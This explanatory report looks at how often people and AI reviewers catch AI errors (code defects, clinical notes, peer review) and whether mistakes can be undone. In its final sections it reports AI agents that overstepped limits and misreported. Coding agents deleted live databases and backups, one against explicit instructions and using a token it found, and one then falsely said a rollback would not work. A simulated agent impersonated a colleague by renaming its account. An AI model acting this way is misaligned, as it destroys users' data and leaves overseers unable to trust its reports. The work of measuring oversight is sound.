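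*Looks Fine to Me* has the most detailed record of how people miss errors. Each of its 36 participants used an AI agent to write six short Python functions. The agent wrote two correctly, and two visibly failed an automated check. The other two each contained a silent defect but passed the check. Participants were told in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of the experiment (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). The researchers worked out how far each of the 71 attempts got:

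| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific fault, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced any evidence that the code was wrong, although most had tried to check it. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal this, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero. When participants had evidence that exposed a defect, they recognised the defect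 in 30 of 35 cases. They seem to have needed help deciding what to test more than a reminder to check.

The second round supports this reading. Participants made extra checks about as often as in the first round (in 32 of 35 attempts, compared with 33 of 36), but their checks exposed the defect more often, and the share who recognised it rose from 31% to 54%. Between the rounds, they had learned how their first three functions performed. One participant who had failed a task said this made them suspect a trap. The 51.4% may therefore describe people who have just learned that the agent makes hidden mistakes, although practice could also explain some of the improvement.

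Both rates depend heavily on the defects and the people. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but some of the extra time presumably went into the repair itself.

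Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 failures, so asking them how sure they were would not have identified these cases.

### When the AI helps its own reviewer

Reviewers often see an AI's answer and its reasons before forming their own view. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied how this affects reviewers' judgement. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions about subjects such as factual accuracy, bias and deceptive behaviour by AI models.

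In the study by Shi and colleagues, one group of raters answered without help. Another saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short explanation. A third worked through a list of smaller questions, many of which Google's Gemini had already answered. The study treated the most common answer from three raters as a committee's verdict.

| | No help | Candidate answers | Smaller questions |
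|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Committee right where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Committee right where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the committees with help did better on questions the model got right and worse on those it got wrong. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that the committees had become much less useful as a check on the model.

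The candidate answers often included the right one, but raters rarely chose it when the model preferred a wrong answer. Of the raters who picked a candidate in those cases, 11% chose the right one in a test about lying and 16% in a test of emotional intelligence. The raters saw the candidates in random order and did not know which one the model preferred. The explanation for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive.

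The 36.7% figure only approximates a catch rate, because the unaided raters were answering questions, not reviewing the model's answers. On a question with several options, a rater could disagree with a wrong answer, and so usefully flag it, without knowing the right one. Replacing the model's answers with those of the unaided committees would have lowered accuracy. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all questions, but they were wrong and Sonnet right on 15.5%.

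The questions were also harder than ordinary work, because Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which a model scored below 70%. They ran the three conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of the fall from 36.7% to 20.6%. In the smaller study by Xu and colleagues, showing raters the model's two most likely answers did not lower their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

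Catch rates also depend on the number of reviewers. In an early version of the data, the unaided group looked stronger on one set of factual questions partly because about seven people had answered each question, compared with about three in the other groups. A catch rate for several reviewers together can therefore overstate how many errors one reviewer would catch.

People did much better at recognising dangerous plans for AI-controlled robots. Unaided committees correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, and committees with AI help correctly judged 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the kind of help. The unaided group for these plans had only 11 people. Still, the result suggests that laypeople can be good reviewers when the danger is visible in the plan and recognising it takes no specialist knowledge.

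### Automation bias among doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The review's clearest experimental estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms.

The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the study measures how radiologists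 respond to advice they think comes from an AI, not how they work with a real product.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a working system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the AI's answers and citations, judged whether each citation supported the AI's answer, and could change their own answers.

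The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The published counts also make it possible to separate the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong:

| | AI right (644 decisions) | AI wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing the AI's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right afterwards | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

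The AI made the physicians more accurate overall, but less accurate on the questions it got wrong. They corrected about a third of its errors in their final answers, even though they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which should protect against automation bias. In the 44 cases where the physician and the AI both started out wrong, no physician ended up with the right answer.

Citations seem to have made physicians less likely to reject wrong advice from the AI. Among the 48 cases where the physician was right and the AI wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought at least one did.

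But Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to think its citations supported it, so the citations may not have caused the change of mind. The groups were small, and the true rate for answers with apparent support could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The physicians also could not consult colleagues or textbooks, as they might at work.

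### Drafts, notes and treatment plans

In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which collected published figures on human reviewers. They caught missing information about as often as factual mistakes.

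epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors and that physicians sent some of the drafts unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* puts the average miss rate at two thirds. Together, these figures imply that only about 20 physicians took part, so the catch rate is a rough estimate.

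Other figures that Fox and colleagues collected are higher. In a study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, which Fox and colleagues regard as an optimistic upper bound. In a study by Shen and colleagues, twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words, with an average of 61.8%. A missing word is easier to notice than a missing fact because the sentence around it may no longer make sense, whereas a note that leaves out an allergy can still read well.

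Two physicians set a human baseline for MEDEC, a test that uses medical notes with incorrect content. One was right about whether a note contained an error 81% of the time, and the other 69%. These figures include notes correctly judged to be error-free, so they don't measure the share of errors the physicians caught.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) had 101 general physicians write treatment plans for cases drawn from real requests for specialist advice. Each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked.

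Physicians wrote better plans with AI access, but they still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. They left out many appropriate recommendations that the AI had given them. Adding all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's, so the physicians must have contributed useful things that the AI missed.

The trial does not report how many of the AI's errors the physicians caught. It does show that people lower the value of the combined system when they ignore good advice, as well as when they accept bad advice through automation bias. In the tests of AI systems alone, omissions made up more than 80% of the errors that could cause severe harm. To correct an omission, a physician has to think of a test or treatment that the AI didn't mention.

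### Noticing bad marks

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured false alarms as well as caught errors. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and explanations, said how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own.

Dong and colleagues had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. Bigger errors were easier to notice:

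| Size of the planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |

Even when the AI's score was off by the full length of the scale, the experts caught little more than half of the errors. They caught undeserved praise somewhat more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

The experts revised 21% of their own scores after seeing an AI score with a planted error, barely more than the 17% they revised after seeing a correct one. Dong and colleagues conclude that people often recognise a problem without changing their rating. But the experts had already given their own scores, so those who rejected the AI's score had no need to revise theirs. Where the AI's score stands unless a reviewer changes it, an error that the reviewer noticed but didn't correct would get through.

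### The rates compared

The table lists the share of errors caught in each study and the kind of catch measured. It omits the trial by Wu and colleagues because that trial has no comparable figure.

| Study | Who checked what | Errors caught | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | Radiologists, suggested mammogram ratings | 20% (inexperienced) to 46% (very experienced) | A correct rating despite a wrong suggestion |
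| Shi and colleagues | Committees of online raters, hard questions | 37% without AI help, 21–22% with it | A right answer where the model was wrong |
| Biro and colleagues, in Fox and colleagues | Physicians, drafted replies to patients | About 25–33% | Dealing with the error |
| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians, answers about skin disease | 34% | A right final answer |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | Programmers, silent defects in code | 28%, then 51% | Fixing the defect |
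| Dong and colleagues | Experienced teachers, scores for videos | 44% | Disagreeing with the score |
| Bedi and colleagues, in Fox and colleagues | Clinicians with the source document | 50% | Finding the omission |
| Shen and colleagues, in Fox and colleagues | Radiologists, missing words | 62% on average | Finding the omission |
| Shi and colleagues | Committees of online raters, unsafe robot plans | 90% without AI help, 81–85% with it | Judging the plan unsafe |

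In these studies, people caught AI errors most often when the error was visible in the text or plan itself, and least often when they needed outside knowledge to reject a wrong answer that looked reasonable. Expertise helps, but the radiologists and physicians still missed more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

These results make a default catch rate of 90% hard to defend. The clinicians READY assumes would have had to find and repair 77% of GPT-5.4's errors, and even that rate is higher than every result in the table except the one for unsafe plans. Specialists with a patient's full record and enough time might reach it.

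### Errors caught in real work

In an experiment where researchers know how many errors there are, they can measure the share that people catch. Records of real work usually show only the errors that somebody found.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually complete record of errors and who caught them. One scientist directed a team of AI agents through three X-ray experiments on films of tiny particles, totalling more than 50 hours. A lead agent assigned the work, and others operated the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. The researchers then used AI models to go through every message and identify who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

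| Errors caught by someone who had not made them, as a share of all corrections | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist | 18% | 8% | 18% |
| The lead agent | 18% | 25% | 22% |

The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but, in two of the three experiments, caught about as many of the others' errors as the lead agent did. The scientist caught some of these errors by looking at the results instead of the code. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent said the setting was in place, but the scientist saw on a plot that the measurements were still at least 0.05 mm apart. Another agent then found and corrected the fault in the program.

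These figures are shares of the errors that the team corrected, not catch rates. If the team had missed as many errors as it corrected, the scientist's 18% share would be only 9% of all errors. This one scientist also helped build the system, and may oversee it better than most of its future users would.

Records of edits are no easier to interpret. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that, when hospitals tried AI-drafted replies with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. This suggests that clinicians were reading the drafts, but they may have edited them for many reasons. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, so some edits may have been made to shorten them. An edited draft can also still contain an error, such as a wrong dose that a clinician missed while improving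 the tone.

Experts may disagree about how many errors an AI has made. Fox and colleagues cite a five-country study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged things that were not errors. In another study they cite, ten clinicians agreed only modestly on whether an automated reviewer's warnings were genuine.

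An organisation can estimate the number of missed errors by having two people review the same work separately. If one finds $n_1$ errors, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ of the errors are the same, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors and the other finds 20, with 15 in common. The estimated total is 40 errors, so the reviewers' catch rates are 75% and 50%. Together they found 35, leaving about five that neither found.

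The formula assumes the reviewers miss errors independently, so it underestimates the total if both tend to miss the same hard errors. If the true total were 60, the catch rates would be 50% and 33%. The method can still show that a catch rate is low, since correlated misses make the estimated rate too high.

### Why test rates may not hold at work

Most of these experiments have much higher error rates than an employer would normally accept. In *Looks Fine to Me*, two thirds of the functions were faulty when the agent delivered them. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later mammogram suggestions wrong, and Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the AI's 120 scores. People who keep encountering errors have a reason to keep looking for them.

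When errors are rare, reviewers may stop looking for them. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one regular AI user described checking a system's work at first, then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The paper's experiment also suggests this, since participants fixed far fewer silent defects when a correct task came between a visible failure and the defect.

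A reviewer's objections are also less likely to be right when errors are rare. Suppose the experts in Dong and colleagues' study kept their catch rate of 44% and their false-alarm rate of 10%, but only 2% of the AI's scores were wrong. In 1,000 scores, they would object to about 9 of the 20 errors and to 98 correct scores. About one objection in 12 would be justified. Reviewers who learn that most of their objections are mistaken will probably object less often, and their catch rate will fall.

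Researchers also have to plant errors they can be sure are errors. Dong and colleagues excluded 8 of their 34 altered scores, for example because the experts' own views were unclear or because recognising the error required knowledge outside the video. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, but 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. Ambiguous or partly hidden errors are therefore likely to be rarer in tests than at work, and they are probably harder to catch.

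Other differences could lead people to catch fewer errors in tests than they would at work. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks felt unimportant and that a serious one would have deserved more checking. At work, a doctor may know the patient whose message an AI has answered, and a programmer may know the project. Reviewers can often look something up, ask a colleague or return to the problem the next day.

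It is hard to say which differences matter more. Published detection rates are probably too high for routine review of output that is nearly always right, especially if each reviewer has a lot to check. They may well be too low for an important decision by an expert with time and good sources. An organisation can reduce the uncertainty by planting errors in its ordinary work at a realistic frequency, without telling reviewers when to expect them. It would need to remove any that reviewers miss before the work goes out.

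## How often AI reviewers catch AI errors

AI reviewers catch many errors that are visible in the text, such as a contradiction or a wrong number, but they miss most omissions. Organisations use AI reviewers mainly because human attention is scarce. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Peer reviewers are nearly always unpaid, and many are early in their careers and already overworked. An AI model can review a paper for less than a dollar.

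King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than strong reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that King and Worthington used ChatGPT to judge the reviews, and that the former editors who also judged them had not read the papers as closely as a reviewer would. A review that editors prefer may still miss serious errors, so researchers also test whether AI reviewers catch planted errors.

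### Planted errors in research papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each. AI models found the first set too easily, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting text instead of altering it. Litvak then tested several general-purpose models and two commercial review services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, and used another AI model to match their comments with the planted errors. These are some of the results:

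| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | Subscription |
| All 11 systems together | 93 | 3,641 | – |

Litvak ran these tests between March and June 2026, so current models may do better. Differences of a few errors between systems mean little. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but different systems caught different errors. Their catches still overlapped a good deal, since 11 independent reviewers with these catch rates would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors between them.

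The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak deleted the details of pre-registration (a study plan that researchers file in advance) and the statement that the authors had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without these, a careful reviewer would ask whether the authors had tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

AI reviewers do better when the evidence of a mistake is in the text they are reviewing. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports high detection rates for logical contradictions planted in conference papers, which a model can find by comparing passages. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted errors such as flipped signs in equations, false claims, circular arguments and misinterpreted results. Litvak reports that their best configuration found 71.6% of the errors across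 eight subject areas.

These figures may not apply to ordinary papers. Litvak spread the errors evenly across categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real research. If authors often leave out important information, an AI reviewer that caught 71 of Litvak's errors would catch a smaller share of the errors in their papers. Both studies used errors planted in existing papers, so they don't measure how often an AI reviewer catches another AI's mistakes.

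### Why AI judges miss omissions

Fox and colleagues studied omissions in the kind of clinical notes that AI "scribes" draft from doctor-patient conversations. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. The usual automated check is an AI judge, a second model that compares the note with a transcript of the conversation.

Fox and colleagues tested judges on 495 notes with one known flaw each. They had removed a fact from 293 of the notes and added or altered something in the other 202. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower than the same note without the flaw, where guessing would succeed half the time. Eight versions of the judge succeeded on 79% to 94% of the notes with added or altered content, but on only 50% to 63% of those with omissions.

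In practice, a judge sees one note and has no perfect copy to compare it with. Two of the eight versions of the judge flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, a respectable rate next to the human ones, but they also flagged 32% of the complete notes, so a flag was only weak evidence of an omission. Among the versions with false alarm rates below 10%, the best flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

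Fox and colleagues think omissions are hard because they leave the judge nothing to examine. A wrong dose is a piece of text that the judge can compare with the transcript, but the question "is anything missing?" doesn't direct it to any particular fact. If this is right, changing how the judge is asked should not help much. They tried five such remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | More notes with omissions flagged, but also more complete notes |
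| Ask for a score from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no | Fewer flags of both kinds |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | A small and unreliable improvement |
| Tell the judge explicitly to report omissions | 26% of omissions caught instead of 13%, with 12% false alarms both times |
| Let an automatic optimiser rewrite the prompt | No improvement on new notes |

Giving the judge specific facts to look for worked better. In one method, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. The system then grades how serious omitting each fact would be, checks whether each one appears in the note, and flags the note if a critical fact is missing. This caught 24.6% of omissions with 2.7% false alarms. A single prompt that told the model to follow a similar procedure and gave it room to reason caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms, at about a tenth of the cost.

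When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, they got only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact.

Both methods still missed most omissions, and they almost always failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. The first method was also worse than an ordinary judge at detecting false statements, because an invented symptom does not remove any fact from the list. A clinic that used it would need another check for false statements.

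Most of the ordinary judges ran without extended reasoning, so the first results may understate what current models can do. With an ordinary prompt, a Gemini model that used extended reasoning caught about 20% of omissions with no more than 4% false alarms. It was still much better at detecting added or altered content.

### Concerns that human reviewers raised

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) compares AI reviewers with people who reviewed the same real instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to work on a particular software project. A mistake in one of these files can affect everything the agent does in that project. Review is the only check, because no automatic test can establish whether an instruction is true or necessary. Yet 72% of the 2,870 changes in the study received no substantive review.

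Three AI review tools received the full project files for 446 changes on which people had raised 1,912 valid concerns. OpenCode found 3.9% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together they found 6.9%.

Under the strict matching rule, two human judges counted a concern as recovered only if they could quote a continuous passage of the AI's review that raised the same concern in the same direction. The AI could use different words or suggest a different fix, but it got no credit for praising or neutrally describing the faulty line, or for raising a valid concern that no human had raised.

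A concern is not always about an error either, so the 3.9% is not a catch rate for errors. About a third of the 1,912 concerns were requests for something missing, such as a prerequisite or an example. Others were about whether a rule was useful or should exist at all, which competent developers can disagree about.

But this doesn't explain most of the shortfall. Yang and colleagues put 551 concerns in categories that are closer to plain errors, such as wrong facts, commands that do not run, and outdated or invented content. The best tool recovered only about 5% of these, and none recovered any of the 38 concerns about invented content. OpenCode even praised a passage of instructions that referred to a directory that did not exist.

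About a third of Codex's reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters, so lack of effort was part of the problem. A human baseline would also help, because two people reviewing the same file might raise quite different concerns. Yang and colleagues point out that AI tools do much better on ordinary code. In one benchmark, individual tools recovered 20% to 32% of the issues, and in another the best tool recovered 73% to 77%. An evaluator therefore can't apply a catch rate for code to written instructions.

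AI reviewers also did better on research papers. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences. Together, the models mentioned 53% to 67% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The study used more AI reviewers than the instruction-file study, and a research paper usually contains more of what a reviewer needs to know.

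A single model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But the average of eight models was only as good as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers, because the models tended to make the same errors, and discussion did not correct those errors. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models and pointing out weaknesses the models had missed, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

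Errors in the AI reviews may also have affected the final decisions. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes another test, in which nine AI models decided whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Some of the conference's decisions may have been wrong, as may some of the weaknesses that humans raised. The main measure of missed weaknesses also doesn't count problems that only the models noticed.

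### What false alarms cost

GPT-5.5 averaged 51 comments on each of Litvak's papers to find about seven planted errors. Many of the other comments may have identified real problems in the original papers, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, so nobody knows how many were wrong. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments.

Measured rates of false alarms vary widely. According to *CMU Paper Reviewer*, 82% to 86% of the points in AI reviews of research papers were factually correct, compared with 92% for the top-rated human reviewers and 79% for the lowest-rated. In a code review benchmark that Yang and colleagues cite, only about 5% of comments were valid when tools were set to find as many problems as possible.

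Someone has to read every comment an AI reviewer makes. Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 points about one paper, and journals often require authors to answer each one. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 53% of developers complained that AI review comments were too long or complex, and 39% that there were too many. About a third said the AI made mistakes because it didn't know things about the project that nobody had written down.

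False alarms can quickly use up the attention that automated review was supposed to save. Fox and colleagues also tested their judges on real notes from three commercial AI scribes, of which about 15% had a confirmed omission. The single-prompt method flagged far more of these notes than it had in the benchmark, so they had to set a stricter threshold. The table applies their measured rates to 1,000 notes, assuming that 150 have an omission:

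| Per 1,000 real notes | Benchmark threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that the judge flags, of 150 | 128 (85.1%) | 48 (32.2%) |
| Other notes that it flags, of 850 | 376 (44.2%) | 44 (5.2%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 52% |

With the benchmark threshold, a clinician would have to recheck half the notes, and three in four of those checks would find nothing. With the stricter threshold, the clinician would recheck only 92 notes, but the judge would miss 102 omissions. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably real omissions that the earlier audit had missed, so the judge may be more accurate than it appears here. Still, an evaluator can't combine the 85% catch rate in the first column with the low false-alarm rate in the second.

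### What a score should report

A score that credits an AI reviewer should report the reviewer's catch rate and false-alarm rate at the same setting. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) makes this possible by giving its reviewers 45 copies with planted errors and 15 without for each collection of papers. The copies without planted errors may still contain genuine mistakes, so the study checks the reviewers' objections to them before counting any as false alarms. For example, it turns objections about numbers into calculations that a computer can run.

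The score should also include separate catch rates for omissions and false statements. The best of the eight ordinary judges caught about 51% of false statements in MEDEC, the collection of medical notes with incorrect content, but only 8% of omissions in Fox and colleagues' benchmark. If omissions make up 54% to 86% of errors, as in the published audits, the judge's overall catch rate would be between 14% and 28%, compared with the 51% an evaluator would report after testing it only on false statements. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two sets of notes.

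Omissions can also distort the raw error rate. If an evaluator uses an AI judge to count a system's errors, the judge will overlook many omissions and make the system look more accurate than it is. The evaluator therefore needs people, or a method that checks for each expected fact, to find the omissions before estimating how many a reviewer would catch.

Evaluators should measure AI reviewers' catch rates, like those of human reviewers, on errors made by the AI system under review. They should discount a flagged error only if the flag leads to a correct repair in time.

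## Whether a caught error can be undone

Catching an error after an AI system has acted prevents harm only if someone can still undo the action. An error is recoverable if someone finds it before the harm becomes permanent, a sound earlier state exists, and restoring that state also reverses any effects outside the system.

A company can usually recover a deleted file from last night's backup. But if an agent has been corrupting customer records for three weeks and the company keeps each backup for only two, every backup contains the error. Effects outside the system are often the hardest to reverse, since restoring a database does not unsend an email or bring back a payment. Sometimes the company can limit the damage in another way, such as by replacing a leaked password, though it can't do the same for a leaked medical history.

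### The expected loss from an error

Let $L$ be the loss if an error stands, and $c$ the average cost of attempting a repair, including any disruption while it lasts. With catch rate $d$ and repair rate $p$ as before, the expected loss per error is

$$(1-d)L + d(1-p)L + dc.$$

The first term covers errors that nobody catches, the second covers errors that someone catches but fails to repair, and the third is the cost of the attempts. The figures below are invented:

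| | Deleted file | Wrong payment | Wrong payment, held for a day before sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the error stands | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Repair rate | 98% | 30% | 100% |
| Cost of each attempt | $20 | $50 | $20 |
| Loss from missed errors | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Loss from caught errors that nobody repairs | $18 | $630 | $0 |
| Cost of attempts | $18 | $45 | $18 |
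| Expected loss | $136 | $775 | $118 |

An evaluator who looked only at the catch rate would expect a loss of $100 in all three cases. The right discount is 86% for the deleted file but only about 22% for the payment, because the bank or the recipient returns the money less than a third of the time. Holding payments for a day solves most of this problem without a better reviewer, as long as the reviewer still finds as many errors within the day.

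Some repairs are not worth attempting. Chasing a misdirected payment is worthwhile only if the attempt costs less than the amount it recovers on average. If a company would spend $50 to recover an average of $30 from a misdirected payment of $100, it would lose less by leaving the error alone.

### Backups that the same fault can reach

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work. Lemkin later wrote, in posts that LatestLY reproduces, that the rollback did work.

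The deletion had therefore not reached the earlier version of the database. Lemkin at first believed the agent's claim that a rollback would not work, even though Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, stated that a rollback also reverses database changes. If he had never tried the rollback, the backup would have been useless. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is an unreliable source on whether the mistake can be undone.

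A fault came closer to destroying the backups at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with its login details while working in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live database. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the deletion took about nine seconds and, according to founder Jeremy Crane, included all the volume's backups.

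PocketOS's data was on servers run by Railway. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave it full control of the account. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used a programming interface that deleted volumes immediately. The deletion also spread to the backups and made them look unavailable.

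Railway also keeps offsite backups for disasters, and it restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. The disruption still lasted about 30 hours, and $c$ should include it even though PocketOS got its data back. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and it now delays deleting the backups too.

PocketOS could not have counted on this rescue. Another Railway customer had lost a volume on April 13. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. An evaluator who read that reply before the PocketOS incident would reasonably have given the backups no credit.

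If an agent's credentials can delete a backup, the backup may be lost along with the live data. This happened to the engineer Alexey Grigorev. After a setup mistake on a new laptop, Claude Code deleted a website's live database, which held years of course data, and Tom's Hardware reports that the recovery snapshots were lost too. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's support staff, according to Fortune (2026).

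In October 2026, the Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge* lost its finished season weeks before release, reportedly because an AI agent deleted it from a server. The backup system had failed, so the producers could not restore the season and had to recut it from raw footage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" instead of AI.

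These incidents became news because they were dramatic, so an evaluator can't use them to estimate how often recovery works. A company can learn more about its own system by restoring a copy of its data and checking whether the agent's credentials could delete the backup. Until the company has done both, the backup gives an evaluator little reason to discount the agent's errors.

### What restoring an agent leaves out

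An agent also has its own state, including its plan, notes and record of what it has done. If an early mistake gets into that state, later steps can build on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. Claude read each run in full and traced the failure to the earliest error that led to it.

In 74 of the runs, the agents kept a wrong belief or plan and used it again. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run and caused a visible failure only much later. An agent, tool or automated check flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded to a problem in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the original mistake. For example, an agent stuck in a loop might choose a different next action but keep the belief that had caused the loop.

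This result looks worse than it is because the sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any run in which an agent fully repaired its mistake and finished the task.

Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it. No human checked these judgements, and nobody reran the agents to test them.

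Restoring an agent's memory can leave damage elsewhere, even when the timing is right. In one simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring its memory would let it start again, but the account would keep the wrong name.

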